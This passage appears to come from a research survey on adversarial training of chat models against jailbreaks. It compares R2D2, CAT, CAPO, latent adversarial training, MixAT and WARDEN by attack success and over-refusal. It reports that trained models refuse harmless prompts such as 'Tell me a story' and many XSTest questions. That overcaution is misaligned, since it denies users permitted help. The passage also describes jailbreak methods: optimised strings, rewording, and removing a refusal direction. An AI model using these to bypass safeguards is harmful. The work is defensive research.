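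Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a method without harmless data. For each harmful prompt, they measured how much more the trained model favours the safe answer over the harmful one than the original model did, on a logarithmic scale. The loss is $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, where $h$ is this gain and $\beta$ is a chosen constant. Training therefore aims for a fixed gain, whereas the $\log p$ version of the away part would keep pushing. They explain that this implicitly limits the KL divergence from the original model and so prevents it from collapsing into refusing everything. The limit is indirect, though. A model could reach the target gain on every harmful prompt and still refuse harmless ones without increasing the loss.

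An explicit retain term has a milder version of the same weakness, because it covers only prompts like those in $\mathcal{D}_u$. If these are ordinary conversations, the term has little effect on how the model responds to a question about killing a Python process.

### A threshold example

A toy model shows when robustness requires a trade-off. Suppose a chat model computes a "harm score" for each prompt and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. An attacker can lower the score of any harmful prompt by 2.

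| Situation | Average harmful score | Threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Attack, low threshold | 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| Attack, middle threshold | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Attack, after training raises harmful scores to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, both errors equal $\Phi(-g/2)$, where $g$ is the gap between the averages under attack and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Only a larger gap lowers both errors. Training can widen it by raising the scores of harmful prompts, as in the last row, or by reducing how far an attack can lower them. How many harmless prompts a robust model refuses therefore depends on how well it separates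 the two kinds of prompt. Raising $\alpha$ alone may only lower the threshold, without widening the gap.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which harmless prompts the model refuses most. Suppose a group of harmless prompts that sound harmful scores 1.5 on average. The model refuses 31% of them at a threshold of 2 and 69% at a threshold of 1, compared with 15.9% of harmless prompts in general at the lower threshold. Training that raises the scores of harmful prompts doesn't help this group, and it makes refusals more frequent if it raises the group's scores too. A model can therefore pass a test made of everyday requests and do badly on one like XSTest.

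Real chat models don't compute one number and compare it with a threshold, so the percentages apply only to the example. But researchers have argued over the same question, whether the gap can be wide enough, for image classifiers, where the attacker can alter inputs of every class. If the attacker in the example could also raise harmless scores by 2, the gap would close completely and no threshold would do better than a coin toss.

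### The dispute over image classifiers

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. Each input has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are very noisy, each with a mean of only $\eta$ times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

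With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single noisy feature predicts the label 51% of the time, but the average of all of them predicts it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the average of the noisy ones from $\eta$ times the label to $-\eta$ times the label, so a classifier that relies on them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't flip the first feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

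Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this choice. If the first feature is right with probability $p$ and the attacker can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$, accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, where $\delta$ is the classifier's ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data doesn't raise this limit, since it comes from the task itself.

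*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) gives a related explanation for why accuracy can fall when models are made robust to a change of environment rather than to an attacker. Accurate models often rely on shortcut correlations that hold only in their training data, so methods that discourage these shortcuts lower accuracy on such data. In chat models, removing a shortcut could instead reduce both over-refusal and successful attacks. If a model refuses because it sees the word "kill", it will also refuse harmless requests that contain the word, and an attacker can get around it by choosing another word.

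Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The first part of the error under attack is the error on unaltered inputs. The second is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary. In the paper's example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between intervals of length $\epsilon$, which is also the furthest an attacker can move an input. The classifier that follows the labels exactly has no error on unaltered inputs and a 100% error under attack. One that always gives the same label, the equivalent of a language model that refuses every request, has a 50% error with or without an attack, and no classifier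 does better under attack.

Their training method, TRADES, adds the usual loss on unaltered inputs to a penalty on the largest change in prediction that an attacker can cause. Raising the weight on the penalty from 0.1 to 5 gave these accuracies, for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Data | Weight | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% |
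| MNIST | 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Making the models robust barely reduced accuracy on the digits but reduced it by nearly ten points on the photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the digits are an easier task, which fits the threshold example.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't look like these constructions. In four datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21, while attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. After they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance in all four datasets was at least three times the usual attack size.

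If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfect under any attack of size less than $r$. An attacked image stays less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, because it started at least $2r$ from the others. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its classes follow normal distributions, whose infinite tails overlap. Their theorem also requires an attack large enough to reverse the noisy features. On this basis, Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

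They concede that distances within a sample don't prove that the classes are separate everywhere. Even if a perfect classifier exists, training may not find it. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so the difficulty lay in generalising to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped. Combined with TRADES on photographs of house numbers, it raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% on unaltered images, so a gap in ordinary accuracy remained.

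*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how, when data is limited, training for robustness can reduce accuracy even if a perfect robust model exists. In its example, a linear model has three weights, and one training point fixes only the third. The true values of the first two are 1 and 0, but the fitting method picks the smallest weights that match the data, so it sets both to 0. A second, correctly labelled point is then added that reveals only the sum of these two weights. The method splits the sum evenly and sets both to 0.5, which makes the second weight wrong.

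The extra data, though correct, has moved the first weight closer to its true value and the second further away. If inputs vary ten times as much along the second direction as along the first, the expected squared error rises from $1$ to $0.25 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.75$.

Their remedy is to train an ordinary model first, use it to label a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and add these to the robust training. This pulls the robust model towards the ordinary one, much as the KL retain term pulls a chat model towards its original on harmless prompts. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one and attacks do not increase its error. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 extra images to adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from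 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training gave 95.2% and 0.8% respectively, so the remedy recovered more than half of the ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training.

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) described a classification problem in which learning to be robust takes more examples than learning to be accurate. Yang and colleagues cite this result, and Hu and colleagues cite it as one explanation for why chat models fail on reworded requests.

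The experiments on data size seem to conflict, but both results could be right. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped ordinary accuracy when examples were few and hurt it when they were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They mention a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, against a weak attacker, the loss can first grow with more data and then disappear. Against an attacker strong enough to change the correct label, it never disappears.

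The theorems are consistent because they make different assumptions about whether an attacker can make one class look like another. For chat models, both situations probably occur. Killing a Python process and killing a person are different requests, and a good enough model should be able to separate them under most attacks. But a nurse and a poisoner may use the same words to ask which medicines are dangerous together. A model that sees only the text can't refuse the poisoner without also refusing the nurse. Neither side's measurements show how common such requests are.

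### Theorems about language models

Fu, Ding and colleagues studied a cost of a different kind, the computation that training needs. Longer attack strings are more effective but take longer to generate, so they asked how long the strings in training have to be. Their theorem concerns the same sort of simplified transformer as the later analysis by Fu and Wang, one that predicts a number from $N$ examples in its prompt. The attacker appends $M_{\text{train}}$ further examples in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ in the test, and shifts each by a limited amount. If each example has $d$ coordinates, the error under attack is at most a constant times

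$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

The last term stays the same if the test string becomes four times as long and the training string twice as long, so training strings need to grow only with the square root of the attack's length.

The proof assumes that training starts from weights of a special form, runs for an infinite time and minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. It also assumes that the appended part is not much longer than the original prompt and that the size of the shifts grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

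The theorem's guarantee is also weak. In its full form, the bound is never below $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of an example's coordinates. A model that ignored its prompt and always answered zero would have an error of only $\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack. The bound is at least four times this error, so it can't show that the trained model is more useful than one that always answers zero.

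The experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against adversarial strings of 5 to 50 tokens ($M_{\text{train}}$), then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens ($M_{\text{test}}$). When the test used the same attack method as the training, the correlation between attack success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 for every model. Training on 20-token strings lowered the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token strings. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

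This supports training on short strings, but not the square root in particular, because any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would correlate with the success rate to some extent. Against two of the other string attacks, the correlation held for only some of the models. An attack in which a second language model rewrites the request succeeded 84% of the time on Vicuna-7B before training and 42% to 55% afterwards. Longer training strings brought no steady improvement against this attack.

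Fu and Wang extended the theory to attacks on embeddings, with the bound given in the previous section. Their proof also needs special starting weights, and it assumes that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Their formula for the trained model shows where its robustness comes from. Take one-dimensional inputs with a variance of 1 and a very long prompt, and let the embedding multiply each input by $e$. The trained model's prediction without an attack is then

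$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+\epsilon^2} \times \text{the correct answer},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack in training. With $e = 1$, the model gives the full answer at $\epsilon = 0$, half of it at $\epsilon = 1$ and a tenth at $\epsilon = 3$. For a fixed embedding, it becomes robust by responding less to its prompt, and in the limit it always answers zero. A larger $e$ counteracts this, because the same attack is then smaller relative to the embeddings.

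The bound also suggests that an embedding matrix should have neither very large nor very small singular values $\sigma_i$. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their spread to the training loss,

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average and $\beta$ is a weight. They tested it on six chat models, using ordinary embedding-based adversarial training as the baseline. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the answer to that of an older model, Davinci003, with a correction for length. The attack success rate is for a gradient-guided string attack.

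| Model | Win rate: original / baseline / with penalty | Attack success rate: original / baseline / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 77% / 37% / 65% | 85% / 13% / 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% / 16% / 29% | 75% / 7% / 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 87% / 68% / 66% | 41% / 24% / 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% / 46% / 30% | 11% / 3% / 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% / 77% / 74% | 71% / 21% / 17% |
| Gemma-2B | 64% / 42% / 40% | 42% / 18% / 16% |

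Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The Vicuna results support this best. Its win rate was much higher and its protection against this attack only slightly weaker, although the success rate of the attack by a second language model doubled from 8% to 16%. The Llama-3.1 results do not support the conclusion, since its win rate fell by 16 points for very little gain.

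The runs with the penalty also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, while the baseline used 0.5, so the retain term counted for relatively more. This alone could explain the higher win rates on Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 on two models and found no clear trend, which they attributed to the optimiser rescaling the gradients. The experiments therefore support the theory only weakly. They do show that the drop in win rate varies widely between models, as the baseline lowered Mistral's by 75 points and Qwen's by only 14.

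Both analyses depend on an analogy between appending a token to a prompt and shifting a numerical example. Fu and colleagues argue that if each token is represented as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, replacing one token with another is a shift of length $\sqrt{2}$. The analogy is reasonable for gibberish strings, but much less so for a request that the attacker rewords or translates.

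Linear regression also has nothing that corresponds to over-refusal. Every prompt has one correct number, the attacker only tries to make the prediction wrong, and there is no prompt that the model should refuse. The theorems give upper bounds on the error under attack, so they cannot show whether robustness must reduce a chat model's compliance with benign prompts. Whether robust chat models refuse more in practice has to be tested with experiments and with audits that compare many models.

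## Experiments with attacks on text, embeddings and hidden layers

Most experiments with chat models use the toward and away losses. They differ mainly in whether the attacker may change the text of the prompt, its embeddings, or the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation). The best-known results are from 2024 and concern small open models that newer ones have since surpassed, but later work still builds on the methods and tests from those experiments.

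### R2D2 and optimised strings

The first method to succeed on chat models was R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika and colleagues introduced together with HarmBench. Its attacker appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. Finding one such string from scratch took about 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters, hence the reusable pool described earlier, which held 180 requests with their strings. Each update had three steps:

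1. Draw 8 requests from the pool.
2. Improve their strings with 5 steps of search against the current weights.
3. Change the weights to lower the sum of the toward, away and retain terms.

The training procedure reset a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the strings varied. The retain term used ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. Training ran for 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight processors.

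They started from the base version of Mistral 7B. The natural comparison is Zephyr, a chat model with the same base and similar training code but no safety training. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which have no accompanying context:

| Kind of attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 83% | 1% |
| Optimised string | 90.5% | 0% |
| Automated search for readable prompts | 97.5% | 10.5% |
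| Prompts written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Second language model rewrites the request | 70% | 57.5% |
| The same, with a branching search | 83% | 76.5% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained against and several others, but it barely reduced the success of an attack in which a second language model rewrote the request. It also did worse when a harmful request came with supporting material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived. Plain requests with such material succeeded 48% of the time against R2D2, compared with 86% against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that broad protection may require training against several different attacks.

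HarmBench presented little evidence of R2D2's usefulness. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades open-ended conversations out of 10, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral's own chat model scored 6.5. The paper concluded that the method preserved general performance, but it did not measure how often R2D2 refused harmless requests.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the search for strings with the embedding attack described earlier. Their version with a retain term, CAT (continuous adversarial training), used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. Their method CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) uses no harmless data. It aims to raise the log of the ratio between the safe answer's probability and the harmful answer's by $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$ the target gain is 1, which multiplies the ratio by $e$, or about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.25$ the factor is 7.4.

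They count 2,570 passes through the model for one R2D2 attack and 20 for one of their own. A full update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO. They estimated that a whole R2D2 training run needed at least 299 times as much computation. That estimate assumes R2D2 used 2,000 updates with 32 attacks each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with 8 attacks each. With these lower numbers, the same formula gives a factor of about 19 for CAPO and 45 for CAT. Actual training times suggest an even smaller saving. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained Zephyr with CAT in 6 hours and 40 minutes on two processors, about a tenth of R2D2's total processor time.

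Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set. They also wrote 40 harmless queries, such as how to bake a chocolate cake, and checked the answers by hand. The two middle columns give attack success rates:

| Model | Training | Optimised string | Second model rewrites | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 27.5% | 100% |
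| | CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | none | 25% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 87.5% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | none | 42.5% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B base | R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

Although users can't type shifted embeddings, training on them clearly protected the models against attack strings that users can type. Protection against rewriting attacks varied much more. On Phi-3-mini, CAT gave no protection and made the model refuse 14 of the 40 harmless queries, while CAPO stopped the attack completely and the model refused only 4. CAPO's better result on harmless queries is surprising because, unlike CAT, it doesn't train on harmless data. Its fixed target may have helped by keeping training from pushing the model too far,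 but results on one model are not enough to confirm this.

In a control experiment, training Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks lowered the string attack's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the benefit came from the attacks, as it had for Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier. In a second experiment, training with one large attack step instead of ten lowered the success rate by 62.5 points. This was more than the ten-step version achieved, but it also reduced usefulness slightly more. Mądry and colleagues had found that one-step training failed completely against a stronger attack on images. The Gemma result covers only one kind of attack, so it doesn't rule out a similar weakness.

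Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, varying $\beta$ and the attack size $\epsilon$. As a stand-in for robustness, they used the loss on the harmful answer after a string attack. A high loss means that the answer stayed unlikely. They measured usefulness with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Setting varied | Most robust model: loss after attack, MMLU | Least robust model: loss after attack, MMLU |
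|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$, from 0.0125 to 0.1 | 14.9, 0% | near 0, 39% |
| $\beta$, from 0 to 0.5 | 6.1, 25% | 0.8, 38% |

Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the most robust models were useless. A small $\beta$ made the model more robust and less useful, as the larger target gain would suggest. In their main discussion, Xhonneux and colleagues link a larger $\epsilon$ to greater robustness and lower usefulness, but their appendix describes the opposite. The first account is more plausible because a larger $\epsilon$ makes the attack harder to withstand. Either way, the sweep shows that the settings matter greatly, but it measures exam scores, not refusals.

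They also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and under string attacks, and suggest using embedding attacks as a proxy because they need less compute. At that correlation, their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, so the idea is promising but not yet established.

### "Tell me a story"

R2D2 answered only 17 of the 40 harmless queries written by Xhonneux and colleagues, which is the 42.5% in the last row of the first CAT and CAPO table. This was the first clear sign that R2D2 had a serious over-refusal problem. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Harmful training sets such as HarmBench's consist largely of commands beginning with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions", and R2D2 had apparently learned to treat this style as a sign of harm. Xhonneux and colleagues deliberately wrote their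 harmless queries in the same style.

A polite rewording could also get a harmful request past R2D2. Of the HarmBench requests that were reworded politely, 12.5% obtained a harmful answer, and the classifier missed some other harmful answers. The rate was 52.5% for Zephyr without adversarial training and 0% for Zephyr with CAT.

The standard benchmarks had not revealed the problem because researchers ran them without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's reply. Without these markers, a chat model behaves more like a pre-trained model continuing a text. Researchers had tested robustness with the template and knowledge without it, so they were in effect testing two different modes of the same model. In real conversations, the template is present for every prompt, including harmless ones.

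The scoring of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also hid refusals, because it only compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers. MT-Bench does use the template, but its questions are phrased differently from the harmful training prompts, which probably explains R2D2's respectable score.

Xhonneux and colleagues then ran 5,700 MMLU questions with the template. R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%), while the Zephyr model without adversarial training refused none. Zephyr with CAT refused 217, fewer than R2D2 but still more than the model without adversarial training. Dékány and colleagues later found that adding the template lowered R2D2's MMLU score from 56.1% to 47.8%, but Zephyr's only from 56.2% to 55.6%.

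The style of the request can't fully explain the refusals. Dékány and colleagues also ran XSTest, whose safe prompts are questions, not commands. R2D2 answered only 33.6% of them and CAT answered 50.8%, although CAT had answered nearly all of the simple harmless queries. Both models had apparently also learned to react to alarming words, which most of the 40 simple queries don't contain. A retain term made of ordinary conversations does little to prevent either reaction, for the reason given in the previous section.

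### How refusal changes during R2D2 training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated R2D2 on Mistral 7B and tested the model at several points. They ran the string attack both with one set of strings reused on every version of the model and with new strings made for each version. Three people also graded the model's answers to 60 harmless prompts.

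| Updates | Success of reused strings | Success of new strings | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless prompts with an at least partly helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 25% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 86.7% |

After 50 updates, the model was close to the refuse-everything solution. It looked perfectly robust but gave no useful answer to any of the 60 prompts. As training continued, it began to answer harmless prompts again, and the attacks worked again. Even after 500 updates, the graders considered only 25% of its answers clearly helpful. A Mistral model trained on ordinary conversations for the same number of updates refused 7.6% of the safe XSTest prompts, and the reused strings succeeded against it 57.8% of the time.

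The attack success rate also differs greatly between reused and new strings. After 250 updates, a test with reused strings would have measured 3.5%, while an attacker who adapted to the model could reach 41.5%.

These results come from a single run on one model, in which Lan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. The model that Mazeika and colleagues released behaves differently. It refuses about two-thirds of the safe XSTest prompts but resists new strings much better. None of the versions that Lan and colleagues tested was both robust and useful, but their rerun illustrates how much the balance between the two can depend on when training stops.

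### Attacks on hidden layers

An attacker can also change the model's internal state after it has begun to process the prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into a first part $f_{\theta_1}$, which turns the input into a hidden state, and a second part $g_{\theta_2}$, which turns the hidden state into an output. Latent adversarial training then solves

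$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big).$$

If the first part of the model only looked up embeddings, this would be an embedding attack. Deeper in the network, the hidden state represents more abstract features of the input. Casper and colleagues hoped that changing these features would trigger failures for which nobody had found an input. Users can't change the hidden state directly, so resistance to such changes is useful only if it also makes the model more robust to real inputs. Some of the states the attacker creates may not correspond to any real input.

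The strongest results were for images. Casper and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs, then tested them on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. They ran each method at many settings and compared the best trade-offs it achieved between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones. By this measure, attacking a hidden layer during training improved the network 68% more than attacking the pixels did. Most of the networks trained on pixel attacks became less robust to the new attacks.

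The advantage of attacking hidden layers almost disappeared for text. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, training with attacks on the third of 24 hidden layers gave an improvement only 1.1% greater than training with attacks on the embeddings. Casper and colleagues also tested trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data to cause bad behaviour. In some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model respond more to its trojan.

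Their attacks simply maximised the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version, in which the attacker aims for particular harmful behaviours (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025). Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with this method and tried both forms of the retain term. With the KL form, the model still answered 93.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of harmful requests. With the form that trains on written answers, that share fell to 52.5%, but the model answered only 38.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and its MMLU score fell to 22.9%, slightly below chance.

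They describe the trade-off as steep and the method as hard to tune. The Llama-3-8B model that the method's developers released had a best-of-all attack success rate of 40% and answered 63.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. When Dékány and colleagues retrained it with the public code, the attack success rate was 67.5% and the model answered 84.4% of the safe prompts. The released model shows that the method can give considerable protection, but others may not get the same result from the public code.

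Refusal-feature adversarial training replaces the search in a hidden layer with a fixed change. It relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that adding or removing a single direction in the hidden state can cause or suppress refusal in several chat models. A simple way to estimate such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is this difference scaled to length 1, removing it from a hidden state $h$ gives

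$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. This removes the part of the state that points towards refusal and leaves the rest unchanged. Yu and colleagues (2025) used this removal during training to simulate an attack, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. The method needs very little compute because it involves no search, but it covers only attacks that similarly weaken the signal that leads to refusal.

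Lan and colleagues applied a related operation to their R2D2 model after 500 updates. At the layer they had selected, they removed three directions that separated harmful from harmless prompts. Here the removal made the model refuse more. The success rate of the reused strings fell from 25% to 0%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8%. In this model, a few shared directions affected both robustness and over-refusal, so changing them reduced one problem but worsened the other.

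### MixAT: reworded prompts and embeddings together

R2D2 and CAT both left models open to attacks that reword the request. Dékány and colleagues therefore combined rewording with the embedding attack. Their perturbation set is

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\},$$

where $R(x)$ contains persuasive rewordings of the harmful request $x$ and $\delta$ is a shift of the embeddings. The rewordings use 40 strategies of persuasion and are cheap to generate. During training, half of the batches start from a reworded request and the other half from the original. The attacker then shifts the embeddings in both cases, and the trainer uses the same three-part loss as in CAT.

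The table gives the best-of-all attack success rate over seven tests, including the plain request, followed by the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered. An ideal model would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 98.8% | 90% / 98% | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 98.8% |
| CAT | 70% / 50.8% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 82.5% / 42% |
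| Rewordings only | 77.5% / 94% | 70% / 84.4% | 85% / 71.6% | 100% / 92% |
| MixAT | 15% / 74% | 25% / 40% | 15% / 40.4% | 7.5% / 47.2% |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 7.5% / 56.4% | 15% / 47.6% | 5% / 46.8% | not tested |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on all four models. This is strong evidence that the choice of perturbation set matters, because the two methods use the same kind of loss. MixAT also resisted prompt-rewriting methods that were not used in its training. Its main remaining weakness was optimised strings. Adding some of these to the training mostly fixed this, but training Zephyr on one processor then took 16 hours instead of about two hours.

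Dékány and colleagues conclude that MixAT gives the best balance between robustness and usefulness. This fits the knowledge scores, which hardly changed, but the XSTest results are much less favourable. With MixAT, three of the four models answered fewer than half of the safe prompts. MixAT was much more robust than CAT, but over-refusal was already high with CAT and remained broadly similar. Over-refusal was again less severe on the 40 simple harmless queries, where the same three models answered 85% to 90%.

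Training on rewordings alone had much less effect on XSTest scores. One possible reason is that rewritten requests are longer and less like XSTest's short questions, so the model doesn't learn to refuse short prompts with alarming words. Consistent with this, a version of MixAT for Zephyr that always started from a reworded request answered 93.6% of the safe prompts, with a best-of-all attack success rate of 12.5%. This would be an excellent balance, but it comes from a single run. Other mixtures gave XSTest scores from 41% to 86%, with no clear pattern.

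The experiments also confirm that attacking the current weights helps. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the training attacks in advance on the original model, the best-of-all attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest examples

WARDEN is the reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, which leaves the attack unchanged but shifts weight towards the hardest of the $n$ training examples. If the KL divergence from equal weights may be at most $r$, the worst case for fixed model weights equals the minimum over $\lambda \ge 0$ of

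$$\lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).$$

$L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ after the attack, and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable when $\lambda$ is near zero. The sum $\lambda+\kappa$ is the earlier $\tau$. An example's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If three examples have a loss of 0 and a fourth has a loss of 2, the fourth's share is 33% when $\lambda+\kappa = 5$, 71% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 0.5, compared with 25% under equal weights.

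Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of setting $\lambda$. In the learned variant, $\lambda$ starts at 5 and changes gradually along with the model's weights. In the optimised variant, the trainer finds the best value for each batch by solving a one-dimensional problem. The table gives the average success rate over four kinds of attack, followed by the share of the 40 simple harmless queries that the model answered.

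| Model and method | Without WARDEN | Learned $\lambda$ | Optimised $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% / 100% | 0% / 65% | 4.5% / 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% / 97.5% | 19.8% / 55% | 12.1% / 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% / 97.5% | 38.6% / 95% | 20.6% / 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% / 85% | 0.3% / 97.5% | 0.1% / 97.5% |

On Llama-3-8B, the learned variant stopped every attack but refused 14 of the 40 harmless queries. The optimised variant avoided these refusals but was only slightly more robust than CAT alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the learned variant's result as the main exception to an otherwise good balance. However, both variants did even worse on harmless queries when WARDEN was combined with CAPO on Zephyr. This may be because CAPO has no harmless data to counteract the extra pressure, but the same combination caused almost no loss on Mistral and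 an improvement on Llama 2.

Stronger reweighting probably did not cause the refusals on Llama-3-8B. The learned variant changed $\lambda$ in very small steps on this model, so $\lambda$ probably stayed near 5, where the weights are comparatively even. In the optimised variant, $\lambda$ can drop quickly, as it did on Mistral, which puts much more weight on the hardest examples. Yet the model trained with the optimised variant answered all the harmless queries. Differences between training runs may have mattered more than the reweighting.

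The evidence for better robustness is stronger, since attack success rates fell in most comparisons, and by more than half for CAPO on Mistral with the optimised variant. But none of the four tests used a second language model to rewrite the request, which was the attack CAT had resisted least well. Zhang and colleagues also did not run XSTest.

### What 40 prompts can establish

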